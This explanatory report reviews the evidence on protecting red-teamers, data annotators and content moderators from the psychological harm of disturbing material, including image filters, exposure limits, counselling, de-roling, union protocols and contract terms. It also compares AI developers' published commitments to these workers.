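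In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023) looked for a filter that would make an image less disturbing without hiding what it showed. Their 107 participants were mostly journalists and human rights investigators. A filter that turned a photograph into a black-and-white drawing lowered the average rating of negative feelings from 2.16 to 1.50 on a five-point scale, and 97% of participants could still describe the picture. A full blur lowered the rating from 2.05 to 1.52, but fewer than 7% could tell what they were looking at.

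That test used a different picture for each filter, so it cannot show which filter is best. In a second test, participants saw the same four pictures through every filter. They rated the fully blurred versions more disturbing than the drawings (3.00 versus 1.98 out of 5), even though the blur hid more. One participant complained that some filters "make you imagine whatever you want".

Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, found that fixed blurring and greyscale did not reduce the immediate harm of viewing disturbing images. They suggest that people may have imagined the missing details. Offering workers an adjustable blur is still reasonable because it is inexpensive and does not seem to reduce accuracy, but developers should not assume that blurred images are harmless.

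*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (2024) reports that a cartoon effect applied to video significantly reduced negative emotions during the task. The evidence for muting comes from interviews. Pendse and colleagues cite moderators who said that disturbing material affected them much more with sound, and who turned the sound off or shrank the picture. No known trial has measured the effect of muting alone.

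### An illustration: one annotator's day

In this hypothetical example, a vendor sends an annotator 400 disturbing images a day. A quarter are copies of images already labelled. A classifier can label 60% of the rest, but the vendor sends 5% of those to the annotator to check its labels. Every image arrives blurred, and she has to unblur one in three to judge it.

| Safeguard | Unblurred images a day, with this safeguard alone | Unblurred images a day, with this and the safeguards above it |
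|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
| Removing duplicates | 300 | 300 |
| Machine screening | 172 | 129 |
| Blurring | 133 | 43 |

Removing the duplicates leaves 300 images. The classifier labels 180 of them and leaves 120 for the annotator. She also checks nine of the 180, so she reviews 129 in total. She unblurs a third of these, so she sees 43 disturbing images in full, 89% fewer than before. She sees the other 86 only blurred, but Lewitzka and colleagues' result suggests that these may still upset her.

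The total depends heavily on the assumptions. Images that confuse a classifier may need a closer look, and if she has to unblur half of them, she will see about 65 in full.

The vendor could also cancel out much of the benefit by giving her more work. If it refills her queue until she is judging 400 disturbing images a day again, she will unblur at least 133 of them, which is no better than with blurring alone. Those images may also be worse, because the software has already handled the easy ones. To protect her, the vendor has to lower her quota as well as install the software.

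### Limits, breaks and refusing a task

There is no good evidence for any particular daily limit. *VModA* (2025), a project on moderating images, limited annotators to 50 images per dataset, let them skip an image or stop at any time, and offered counselling. No annotator reported a psychological problem, but people can have symptoms without reporting them. A vendor that sets a limit should therefore check on its workers regularly and lower the limit if they are struggling.

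Rotation spreads the same material over more people. If harm rises steeply with exposure, it is better for ten people to see 40 images each than for one person to see all 400. But if a few images are enough to harm someone with a history of trauma, rotation exposes more people to that risk. No known trial has tested which effect is larger. Until one does, it makes sense to reduce the total amount of material first, then rotate the rest only among people who have agreed to see it.

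What people do during breaks may also matter. *Awe versus Aww* tested whether pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would help more than 300 experienced moderators as they judged 200 invented posts, and found little benefit. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, describe that result as an increase in stress and distress. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques*, however, pleasant videos between the disturbing ones reduced negative emotions. The moderators in *Awe versus Aww* are probably a better guide to people who do this work for months, and those with the longest experience reacted most negatively. Neither experiment shows whether a longer break away from the screen would help.

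No known trial has tested the freedom to refuse a task, but it is still a sensible protection. A worker may know that she can read about war but not about child abuse, and her employer has no other reliable way to find out. But refusal can cost workers money. *VModA*'s researchers paid annotators for completed work, so an annotator who refused a task could have lost pay.

Payment by the task can also discourage people from using protective tools. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people who saw milder phrases took 26 minutes to judge 100 comments, compared with 18 minutes for those who saw the originals. At a fixed price per comment, they would have earned 31% less an hour. If the vendor pays by the hour and sets no quota, it bears the cost of the extra time. No known trial has compared annotators' health under the two payment systems, but a vendor that wants annotators to work more slowly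 should pay them for the added time.

### Colleagues, managers and counsellors

Pendse and colleagues describe a survey in which moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, as were those with access to mental health services. Those who used the services were not significantly less distressed, but people who feel worse have more reason to see a counsellor, which could hide any benefit of counselling.

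Some moderators also avoid counselling because they fear that the counsellor will report them to their employer, or that the details will traumatise the counsellor. Spence, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, interviewed 11 people who moderated child abuse material. According to Sarridis and colleagues, these moderators valued social support and preferred specialised, mandatory therapy. If sessions were mandatory, workers would not have to admit that they needed help, though some might resent having to talk. A vendor could require workers to attend a first session and let them decide what to discuss.

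There is a lack of trials of support for AI workers, so the best available evidence comes from other dangerous jobs. In a 2010 trial, Greenberg and colleagues randomly assigned Royal Navy warships to a programme that trained sailors to support shipmates after a traumatic event. The programme did no harm but did not significantly improve the crews' mental health. Annotators often work alone or are afraid to discuss confidential projects, so they may gain more from organised peer support than sailors, who already live together.

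Training managers in mental health may reduce work-related sick leave among their staff. In a 2017 trial in an Australian fire service, Milligan-Saville and colleagues gave some managers a four-hour course on the subject. Over the next six months, work-related sick leave fell among their staff and rose among the staff of untrained managers, a difference of about six and a half hours per employee. Part of the change may be chance, because the result was only just statistically significant and the trained managers' staff had started with more sick leave.

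This finding could apply to an outsourcing firm with shifts and supervisors. A trained supervisor might have treated Aoife's sleeplessness as a warning sign instead of raising her quota. The finding is less relevant to an Outlier contractor who has no manager to tell.

### Resilience training

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, followed 311 moderators through its own resilience programme over 18 months. Their scores for stress, burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed stable, which the company says proves that such programmes work. But scores would also stay stable if the training did nothing and the job did not harm moderators' mental health, or if those who deteriorated left. To distinguish between these explanations, TaskUs would need to compare them with similar moderators who did not receive the training.

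McDonough and colleagues describe a three-month study of a resilience programme with a similar result. Burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed the same, while resilience fell slightly. They cite the study as an example of a safeguard with limited effect, so similar results have been used as evidence both for and against this kind of training.

A trial that Wild and colleagues reported in 2020 is more informative because it had a comparison group. Of 430 emergency workers in England, some took a group resilience course and others received information online. The course worked no better than the information. Emergency workers differ from annotators in that they face danger as well as distressing scenes, but the result gives little reason to make such a course the main safeguard.

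Short, specific instructions may do more. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* reports two studies of warnings that told people, before they saw a disturbing image, how to manage their reactions. The techniques included distraction and reappraisal, which means thinking about the image differently. The instructions reduced distress, but the participants were viewers, not moderators. An annotator who must examine every detail of an image cannot easily distract herself from it, so reappraisal would probably suit her better.

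### Why one debriefing session is not routine care

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, advises against using psychological debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD. In a debriefing, people go over what happened and how they felt, often in a single session within days of the event. An employer may want to bring in a counsellor to run one after a team has seen something especially shocking.

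In a 1997 trial by Bisson and colleagues, 26% of burns patients who received debriefing had PTSD thirteen months later, compared with 9% of those who did not. The debriefed patients had worse burns to begin with, which may explain some of the gap, but the trial provided no evidence that debriefing helped. Going over the event while people are still very upset might strengthen the memory or lead them to see a normal reaction as an illness. Most people recover from a traumatic event without treatment.

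Group sessions for emergency workers look less risky. In a 2014 trial, Tuckey and Scott studied 67 volunteer firefighters who had been through a traumatic incident together. Debriefing had no significant effect on post-traumatic stress, though the debriefed firefighters drank less afterwards than those who had only been screened. Either trial is hard to apply directly to annotators, who may see hundreds of disturbing items a week and have no single event to discuss.

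A manager can still support people in distress by offering practical help, time away from the material and a conversation for anyone who wants one. NICE recommends following up within a month when someone has milder symptoms after a trauma, and offering treatment to those who develop PTSD.

Playing Tetris straight after viewing disturbing material looks more promising. Zhang and colleagues mention the video game as an option for content workers. In 2018, Iyadurai and colleagues tested it with 71 people in a hospital emergency department after road accidents. Patients who briefly recalled the accident and then played the game had 62% fewer intrusive memories over the following week than those who did a simple writing task. The game may compete with the memory for visual attention. However, each patient had experienced one recent accident, and nobody knows whether the method would help someone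 who sees disturbing images every day.

### What red-teamers could borrow from other professions

For testers who have to play harmful roles, Pendse and colleagues look to actors, some of whom find a role hard to leave behind. For example, actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to experience similar symptoms.

To prevent this, actors use "de-roling", a routine for separating themselves from a character. A red-teamer who plays a child abuser could use a separate account for the role, then log out and move to another room when she finishes. She could also think of the abuser as a separate person whose words she had borrowed. Afterwards, the team could discuss how the role felt. Actors also call this debriefing, but it is a regular conversation about playing a role and need not involve reliving a trauma.

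Some therapists become exhausted by seeing similar cases without feeling that they make a difference, so Pendse and colleagues suggest giving red-teamers varied projects and explaining what the work is for. They also suggest following conflict photographers in treating exposure to distressing material like radiation and watching for signs of having had too much. Each tester would learn her own early signs, such as drinking more, becoming tearful, doubting the point of the work or feeling sick.

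Most of these ideas are plausible, but few have faced a test.

| Borrowed from | Practice for red-teamers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Stepping out of the role after each session | No known trial with red-teamers |
| Actors | Talking regularly with the team about how a role felt | No known trial with red-teamers |
| Therapists | Varied projects and a clear sense of purpose | No known trial with red-teamers |
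| Conflict photographers | Watching for personal signs of overexposure | No known trial with red-teamers |
| Conflict photographers | Imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen | Tested on online workers, with no effect on anxiety or the number of intrusive thoughts |
| Moderators | Smaller pictures and muted sound | Moderators recommend them, but no known trial has isolated either |
| Moderators | Paid peer supporters who have done the job | Surveys link talking to colleagues with less distress |
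| Moderators | Reminders of the good things people make with AI | The closest tests, of pleasant material between tasks, had mixed results |
| Moderators | Telling testers what the developer fixed because of them | No known trial with red-teamers |

McDonough and colleagues tested imagined bulletproof glass as a safeguard. They asked 202 Mechanical Turk workers to moderate 32 images, half of which clearly broke the rules by showing, for example, a dead body. About half of the workers imagined a thick pane of glass between themselves and each image, and were reminded three times to do so. Everyone then read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

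The images came to mind about nine times on average for people who imagined the glass and ten times for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anxiety rose by about five points in both groups, on a scale from 6 to 24. Among people who had intrusive thoughts, those who had imagined the glass found them less vivid (an average of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.6) but not significantly less distressing.

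Forty of the 100 people who imagined the glass thought it had helped, but their anxiety rose more than that of the other 60. They may have been more sensitive to the images and therefore keener to believe in the glass. Even so, the result is another reason not to judge a safeguard by how much people like it. Pendse and colleagues present their suggestions as strategies that have succeeded in other professions, but a practice can be popular among journalists without reducing harm, as imagining the glass was.

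De-roling is worth testing on its own. A developer could teach the routine to half of its red-teamers for a month, measure guilt, sleep and intrusive thoughts in both halves, and then teach the others.

### Care after the job ends

Treatment has much stronger evidence than most attempts at prevention. In a 2019 trial, Bryant and colleagues offered cognitive behavioural therapy to 100 emergency workers with PTSD. After 12 weekly sessions, their symptoms had fallen much further than those of people still on the waiting list. The result should apply fairly well to annotators with PTSD, since the emergency workers also faced repeated trauma at work. People whose main problem is depression or moral injury may need a different treatment.

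Annotators and red-teamers may lose access to care when they need it. A contract can end within weeks, while symptoms may last for months or appear only later. An employer's counselling service is of little use to people who no longer work there, and they may be afraid to describe the material to another therapist because they signed a confidentiality agreement.

A developer could pay into a fund that an independent clinic runs for former workers, and state in every contract that workers may tell a clinician what they saw. The clinic could contact each person one, six and twelve months after the work ends and offer treatment to anyone who is ill. It should also publish how many people recover, without naming them, because no known study has followed former annotators long enough to find out.

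## What do laboratories and researchers promise the people who do this work?

Google expects the outsourcing firms that moderate its content to support moderators for at least six months after they leave, and moderators' unions want two years. AI developers make much vaguer public promises to red-teamers and annotators. Several endorse fair pay, consent and mental health support without giving amounts or saying who will provide them. Anthropic has more detailed standards for crowd workers, but it puts them in contracts with vendors, so the workers may have no way to enforce them.

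### Anthropic's 2022 study

Anthropic described its early treatment of red-teamers in unusual detail. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 American crowdworkers, 307 through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The workers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say offensive and harmful things. Upwork freelancers then read and rated 1,000 of the resulting conversations.

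Before they began, the researchers read studies of content moderation and used their professional networks to find and interview trust-and-safety staff, who deal with harmful content at technology companies. On the staff's advice, the researchers warned everyone doing the work about the material and encouraged them to take breaks, limit their exposure and alternate it with less harmful tasks.

The attackers chose their own topics, so they could avoid subjects they found painful. The reviewers did not choose the topics, so they saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. They also shared a group chat with the researchers, because the trust-and-safety staff had stressed the value of social support.

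The same staff recommended paying people for their time, since quotas add to the stress. Anthropic did this for the reviewers, who earned at least $20 an hour. Attackers on Mechanical Turk were instead paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. At two sets an hour, that came to at least $15, California's minimum wage at the time. Because they were paid by the set, attackers received nothing for time spent on the walks the researchers advised them to take.

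Payment by the task may have hurt the research as well. Some attackers reused a template, asking for insults and changing only the target or first letter each time. Ganguli and colleagues thought these attacks were low quality, and noted that Mechanical Turk workers have an incentive to finish as many tasks as they can.

### Who answered the well-being survey?

The reviewers could choose to fill in a survey, at first after every 100 conversations. It asked how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The researchers received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "ashamed" and 1.73 for "attentive", and some reviewers wrote that the tasks were fun.

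Pendse and colleagues cite Anthropic's study, by Ganguli and colleagues, as one in which red-teamers felt positive about their tasks. But the published survey figures come only from the people who read the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues say the people who wrote the attacks also enjoyed their task, without giving figures for them, so the survey doesn't show whether writing attacks makes people feel guilty.

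The average can also be low even if a few reactions were bad. An average of 0.31 across 49 responses is a total of about 15 points, which could come from fifteen slightly upset responses, or from three "very" upset responses and three slightly upset ones. The researchers report no survey from after the work ended, when some symptoms might have appeared.

Willing participants are a poor guide to how other people would react. About 50 of the attackers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Anyone who hated the work could stop after one set, so most of the data came from people who could tolerate it or badly needed the money. The reviewers were a small group whom the researchers knew fairly well, and at least one asked for more work, which gave that person a reason to sound positive. By contrast, Aoife, the hypothetical Dublin annotator, did not choose her material and could not easily leave.

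Ganguli and colleagues said they had not settled which protections a red team needs, and they called on developers and researchers to agree on common standards.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes how the company trained and tested the models. In it, Anthropic promises to work only with platforms that are committed to fair pay and safe workplaces and that follow its wellness standards for crowd workers. The promise covers people who do "safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which includes red-teaming. The card gives no pay rate or hourly limit and refers readers to Anthropic's procurement contracts for the standards.

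Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores how much the company discloses, quotes a clause from an earlier contract that required vendors to "comply with the minimum expectations and consider implementing best practices". A vendor that considered the best practices and rejected them all would still have complied, so the protection depended on what Anthropic counted as a minimum.

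Stanford CRFM found significant information about Anthropic's labour protections but none about pay, and did not give it the point for disclosing how it treats data workers. To earn the point, a developer has to disclose workers' pay and protections, and any country where at least a quarter of them live. A developer can also earn it by saying that it does not know. The score therefore measures openness, and a developer may score well but still treat its workers badly.

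OpenAI's fullest statement on red-teamers is brief. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, acknowledge that thinking like an adversary can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. They call mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent "crucial". But they don't say what OpenAI pays, who provides the support, or how long anyone should spend on harmful material.

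Google DeepMind revised its rules with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups. According to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, DeepMind no longer lets its staff reject large numbers of completed tasks at once without a reason, which often costs workers their wages and lowers their ratings. DeepMind pays people for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud, and uses only vendors that pay workers in cash instead of vouchers. These rules also leave workers freer to take breaks, because they can count on their pay.

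Microsoft's red team wrote in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that testers need mental health support and a way to disengage. Meta has said that it requires outsourcing firms to provide on-site support. Four of Meta's red-teamers asked the audience at a 2024 DEF CON hacker convention talk to "be kind to your red teams!" (quoted by Pendse and colleagues). A worker or an inspector would struggle to show that a company had broken promises this general.

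### The protocols compared

The most specific protocols are for content moderators. Google's *Wellness Standards for Sensitive Content Moderation*, as they stood in April 2024, set out what the company expects of its suppliers. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, presents the unions' version in *The People Behind the Screens*, for which it surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty. The unions launched their protocols in June 2025 and addressed them to companies including TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI, according to the federation's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025).

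| Clause | Anthropic's 2022 study | Google's supplier standards | The unions' protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Specific warning in the instructions | Accurate job description, with examples at interview | The same, plus the productivity targets |
| Consent | Workers accept the terms before they start | Signed form about support and transfers | Signed form about support and policies |
| Right to stop | Attackers choose topics and reviewers can skip | Request to opt out, with no loss of pay | Request to change queue, with no penalty |
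| Exposure limit | Workers set their own | 5 hours a day | 1 hour a day and 5 hours a week |
| Pay | By the task for most attackers, by the hour for reviewers | Full pay for the shift | A living wage, with no quotas for the worst content |
| Counselling | None listed | Licensed clinician, available every shift | Independent therapist, available in paid hours |
| Follow-up | Survey of reviewers during the work | 6 months of support after leaving | 24 months of support after leaving |
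| Who answers for a breach | Nobody named | The supplier | Employers, with elected safety committees to enforce protections |

Google's standards for people who review graphic, violent or sexual content for its products may already cover some annotators. They apply to reviewers who have a Google badge or access to its systems. Someone who rates violent output from Gemini in Google's own software could qualify, but a crowdworker who does the same job on a vendor's platform probably would not.

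Over a five-day week, Google's exposure limit would allow 25 hours and the unions' limit would allow five. The gap may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the unions' limit covers "egregious" content and Google's covers sensitive content more broadly. There is no good evidence for either number, but a fixed limit at least lets a moderator show that her employer exceeded it.

Under Google's standards, a supplier must acknowledge a moderator's request to opt out within one business day. But the supplier only has to "consider" giving her other work, and the standards set no deadline for moving her, so she could spend weeks more on the same material. Two moderators told UNI Global Union that they could switch off the worst content on their platform, but then received few or no tasks and no pay for that time.

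Productivity targets can undermine other safeguards too. Some moderators told UNI Global Union that they had to unblur images to label them precisely, and that using the blurring tool hurt their performance scores. Productivity bonuses made up as much as half of some moderators' pay. This is a good reason for the unions to oppose quotas for the worst content, even if the employer guarantees a basic wage for the whole shift.

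Under its standards, Google expects suppliers to offer individual counselling sessions of at least 45 minutes during each shift, while the unions ask for one a month. But the unions want therapists who work through the union or under its joint management. One moderator said the company's therapist was there only "to assess if we're still fit to work", and few people will confide in a therapist they suspect of doing that.

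The unions also want confidentiality agreements to leave workers free to discuss health, safety and working conditions. Pendse and colleagues suggest that existing agreements may not stop testers from discussing their emotional experiences. Workers can't safely rely on an uncertain exception, so developers should state it in the contract.

Google makes suppliers "solely responsible" for running the work safely, although it sets the daily limit, reviews their compliance and expects a report at least every quarter. If a supplier falls short, Google may reconsider the contract. That threat gives the supplier a reason to comply, but if Google carries it out, the moderators may lose their jobs. An injured moderator's lawyer should ask for the quarterly reports, which could help show what Google knew.

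Partnership on AI (2024) gives developers questions to ask a vendor before signing a contract, including how workers can complain, how they can move to another project, and how many quit or lost their jobs in the past year. The last question is especially useful because a survey of current staff misses those who left. However, a developer can ask every question and still choose a vendor with terrible answers.

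### Why ethics review often misses annotators

Suppose a university researcher pays Rosa, the hypothetical annotator in Fresno, to label 1,000 violent messages. If the researcher is studying how the messages affect her mood, she is a research subject, and an ethics board will probably ask about risk, consent and her right to withdraw. But if she labels the same messages to train a filter, the board may regard her as staff and ask nothing.

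American federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. A board can reason that Rosa's labels are information about the messages, not about her. This may help explain why all the university task designers Qian and colleagues interviewed said their boards had exempted them from the stricter rules. The federal rules also apply mainly to research the government funds or conducts, so a company that pays for its own labelling can usually ignore them.

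The ethics board treats annotators as staff, so it leaves their protection to employment law. But that law may not cover Rosa, an annotator who works as a contractor. Treating annotators as staff would be reasonable if they had the protections that staff normally have.

A person can also be both a worker and a research subject. In Anthropic's study, the red-teamers supplied data for training models, and the researchers estimated each one's skill at attacking and asked about their age, ethnicity and disabilities. A review board that had to choose one category would have missed part of their role.

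DeepMind's procedure largely avoids the problem. Its reviewers decide whether a project involves research participants or data workers, but all projects use the same application form, and the reviewers assess each one against best-practice guidelines. A university could do the same without waiting for the legal definition to change.

Academic guidance is starting to address the gap. *Ethics of Data Work*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, finds that academic societies' ethics codes rarely cover outsourcing to platform workers. It proposes principles for researchers who hire them, based on two focus groups and two expert workshops in 2024. Workers also seldom get a say in the risk warnings they must rely on. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three platform representatives to help design such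 warnings.

Kirk and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, give advice on protecting people who handle harmful text, as well as those who read about it or appear in it. They distinguish harmful text that a project sets out to study from harmful text that turns up in unrelated work. An ethics form that covers only projects studying abuse would miss the second kind, such as the sexual requests that reached contractors assigned to judge Copilot's image edits. Kirk and colleagues also offer a documentation standard, HarmCheck, for recording the risks and what researchers did about them.

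### Turning a promise into an obligation

A developer can make its promises binding on a vendor by writing them into the supply contract, as Anthropic says it does. If the vendor breaks them, Anthropic can demand a remedy, but an annotator usually can't. English law lets a contract give an outsider the right to enforce a term, but commercial contracts often exclude that right.

A better contract would let anyone assigned to the project enforce its limits on exposure, its pay rules and its promise of care afterwards against the developer as well as the vendor. No AI developer is publicly known to have agreed to such a clause, but clothing brands, which like AI developers did not employ the people who did the work, have accepted something close to it. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, brands signed a safety agreement with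 two international union federations, including UNI Global Union. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and in 2018 one brand settled such a case for $2.3 million, most of it to make factories safer.

An outside audit is easier to arrange but has less force. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at the University of Oxford, scored 16 online work platforms out of ten, and nine got two points or fewer. In a separate assessment, Fairwork (2025) reports that HITL, a data-work company, changed some of its policies and practices in response to the research.

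Fairwork's principles for AI work require companies to assess and reduce psychosocial risks, including those from traumatic content. Its principles for online platforms also require documented penalties for clients who endanger workers' health. This rule is valuable for annotators because the client often chooses the material they work with.

An auditor can also hold a company to a firmer standard than the company sets for itself. Appen, a data-labelling company, says in its *Crowd Code of Ethics* that it will "strive" to pay above the minimum wage. Fairwork (2025), which assessed Appen in December, includes minimum pay standards in its benchmark. It is easier to check a payslip against the legal minimum than to prove that a company did not strive to exceed it.

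Companies' self-assessments deserve less trust. Telus told TIME that it believed it already complied with all eight of the unions' protocols. The eighth is respect for the right to organise, yet UNI Global Union cites media reports that Telus dismissed moderators in Turkey who tried to form a union. An auditor could interview those moderators but could not reinstate them. A developer could give audits more force by refusing to hire any vendor that scores below a certain level.

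A collective agreement gives workers a direct role in setting their terms and checking that their employer keeps to them. At the end of 2022, Teleperformance, an outsourcing company with about 490,000 employees, signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union that commits it not to oppose unions. Teleperformance's moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement, and those in Portugal and Kenya are organising under the global one. UNI Global Union does not mention any exposure limit in the Colombian agreement, so annotators who want to copy it should make sure theirs includes one.

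Freelance red-teamers have no single employer to bargain with. Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body modelled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which could negotiate recovery time after role-play and help people who move between short contracts get health insurance. But actors are usually employees of each production, and independent contractors in the United States may break competition law if they bargain together over pay. A professional body could still publish standards and advise its members to refuse projects that do not meet them.

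Research funders and publishers can impose conditions too. US federal rules on human subjects already apply to government-funded research, so a funder could extend a similar review to annotators who read harmful material. No public funder is known to have done so.

Some publishers already ask about annotators. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major conferences on language technology, uses a checklist to ask authors whether they reported the instructions they gave annotators, including any warnings of risk, and how they recruited and paid the annotators. But authors can answer "no" and explain why. Rothschild, Shapiro and colleagues propose that any paper that uses crowdworkers to source or label training data should come with a cover sheet on how those workers were treated. They based the sheet partly on demands from workers' organisations.

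Peer reviewers would still have only the researchers' account. A conference could ask authors to give every annotator an address for complaints and to submit a log of hours and exposure with the paper. It could delay publication if the log showed the researchers had exceeded their own limits.

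## Can workers be protected without weakening safety research?

Most protections for red-teamers and data annotators require developers to spend time or money but do little damage to the research. Two conflicts would remain even with a generous budget. Someone has to look at the cases that software cannot judge, and testing a model for child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime.

A developer can often tell a real conflict from a convenient one by asking whether twice the time and money would remove it.

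### Blurring, short sessions and accuracy

Blurring lowers accuracy if workers can't undo it, but Das and colleagues found no such loss when workers could uncover small areas with the mouse. Concern about accuracy is therefore a good reason to avoid blurring that workers can't undo, but not to reject blurring altogether.

With text, the clearest drawback is slower work, since people took longer with softened comments in Park and colleagues' experiment. A vendor with a fixed quota would count that as lost output, but it would only delay the labels for a researcher without a deadline.

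Some judgements require the original material. A tester may need colour to tell blood from mud, and software that softens a comment may remove the word that made it a threat. If the tool records how often people uncover each kind of material, the developer can learn where blurring wastes effort.

No known study has compared red-teamers' accuracy under different daily limits. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them within about half an hour, which favours short sessions. But some faults appear only late in a long conversation, and a tester who has to stop halfway may lose track of what she was testing. The developer could let her save the conversation and return to it the next day. The red-teamers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues typically worked for an hour and a half at a time, so short sessions are at least practical.

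Speed can do more damage to the data than breaks do, as Anthropic found when it paid attackers by the set in 2022.

### Rotation and expertise

Rotating testers to other subjects can waste knowledge that took months to acquire. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had studied white supremacist blogs. If a developer moved such a tester to another subject, a replacement would have to read the blogs too, so rotation would expose a second person and lose some of the first one's skill.

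Such people are also hard to replace from within the company. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees who red-team may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics, and that their employers don't reward it. Newcomers can still be useful when a test needs variety more than depth. More than 2,000 volunteers, some of them complete novices, tested models at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. But novices may miss a coded insult that a specialist would recognise.

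The developer can keep the specialist but reduce her testing, for example to two mornings a week. She could spend the rest of her time writing guidelines, checking repairs from written descriptions or training a classifier on the terms she has learned. This costs more because the developer needs a second specialist to do the same amount of testing, but it also makes the project less dependent on one person, who may fall ill or resign.

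### Who tests the worst material if people can refuse?

Letting red-teamers refuse topics can leave gaps in a test. Anthropic's red-teamers chose their own topics in 2022, which protected them, but a developer can't conclude that a model is safe on a subject just because nobody attacked it there. The developer should record how much testing each category received and treat an avoided category as untested.

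Refusals can also increase the burden on other workers. In the hypothetical Melbourne test, twelve people each judged 100 disturbing images a day for ten days. Suppose three decline. If the company keeps its deadline, the other nine must judge 133 images a day and exceed their two-hour limit by about 40 minutes. If it keeps the limit, they finish on the fourteenth day. The total viewing time is 240 hours either way, so the company pays no more for the viewing itself. But it must accept a delay of four working days or recruit three more people, and it should provide other paid work for those who declined.

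If workers lose pay by refusing, the worst material will go to the people who most need the income. A bonus for disturbing work doesn't clearly solve this, because it pays people something for the risk but also increases what they lose by refusing. Offering a milder task at equal pay makes workers freer to refuse, though the developer may then find too few volunteers for the disturbing work.

The shortage may be worst where few people can do the test well. Someone who has suffered a particular kind of abuse may recognise forms of it that others miss. Gillespie and colleagues warn that companies may rely unfairly on minority employees, and that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. A developer could pay such people as expert advisers to define what counts as harmful and review a small sample, instead of asking them to write hundreds of insults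 against themselves. But their advice may not reveal everything that their own testing would, so more money would not entirely remove the conflict between protecting workers and doing thorough research.

### Secrecy and asking for help

Developers have a good reason to keep an unrepaired fault secret, because someone could use it to cause harm. But a tester rarely needs to reveal the fault to get help. A clinician needs to know that the tester spent a week playing a child abuser and now can't sleep, but not which prompts worked.

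Fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement can still keep a tester silent. Gillespie and colleagues add that testers may avoid discussing their work at home to protect their families from it, and they think support from people who do similar work may be among the most effective forms of help. Some red-teamers have started informal online communities to share strategies, but a tester with a strictly worded contract may not know what she can safely say there.

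American law provides only a partial exemption. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. The exemption does not mention therapists or colleagues.

A developer could use a contract clause like this: "You may discuss your health, your working conditions and the general nature of your work with anyone. You may describe the material itself to a clinician, a lawyer, a union representative or a regulator. Until we have repaired a fault, you may discuss it in detail only with people assigned to the project." Clinicians already owe their patients confidentiality, so the added risk is small. For material that is illegal to possess, the clause should say that the worker may describe it but must never bring a copy.

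A peer group from several companies would need stricter limits, such as a ban on naming products or repeating prompts. Members could still talk about guilt, sleep and unreasonable quotas. The secrecy should also have an end date. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a software fault before they publish it, and a developer could adopt a similar deadline for faults it can fix.

### What automation removes

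Developers can have one model write test prompts and another grade the replies. If the graders are accurate, people read far fewer outputs. No known study from 2025 or 2026 has measured how many hours of human exposure this removes, or whether the testers who remain are healthier.

The research gives reasons to doubt that exposure will fall to zero. Zhang and colleagues noted concerns about whether automated red-teaming covers enough kinds of harm and how much it reduces exposure. Models have improved a great deal since that study, so the doubts about coverage may now be too pessimistic. But in 2026 Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, still listed reducing human exposure among 15 open problems. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection technology non-profit Thorn, argues that image models are especially vulnerable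 to unusual prompts and therefore still need thorough testing by people.

In an automated test, people still decide cases where the grader has low confidence, check a sample of its high-confidence decisions, and look for kinds of harm it hasn't been trained to recognise.

The second job may require a person to read only a few hundred outputs. If 1% of the outputs a grader calls harmless are actually harmful, a person who reads 300 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes (0.99^300). A clean sample of 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. The sample doesn't need to grow with the test, so automation can save a lot of reading in large tests.

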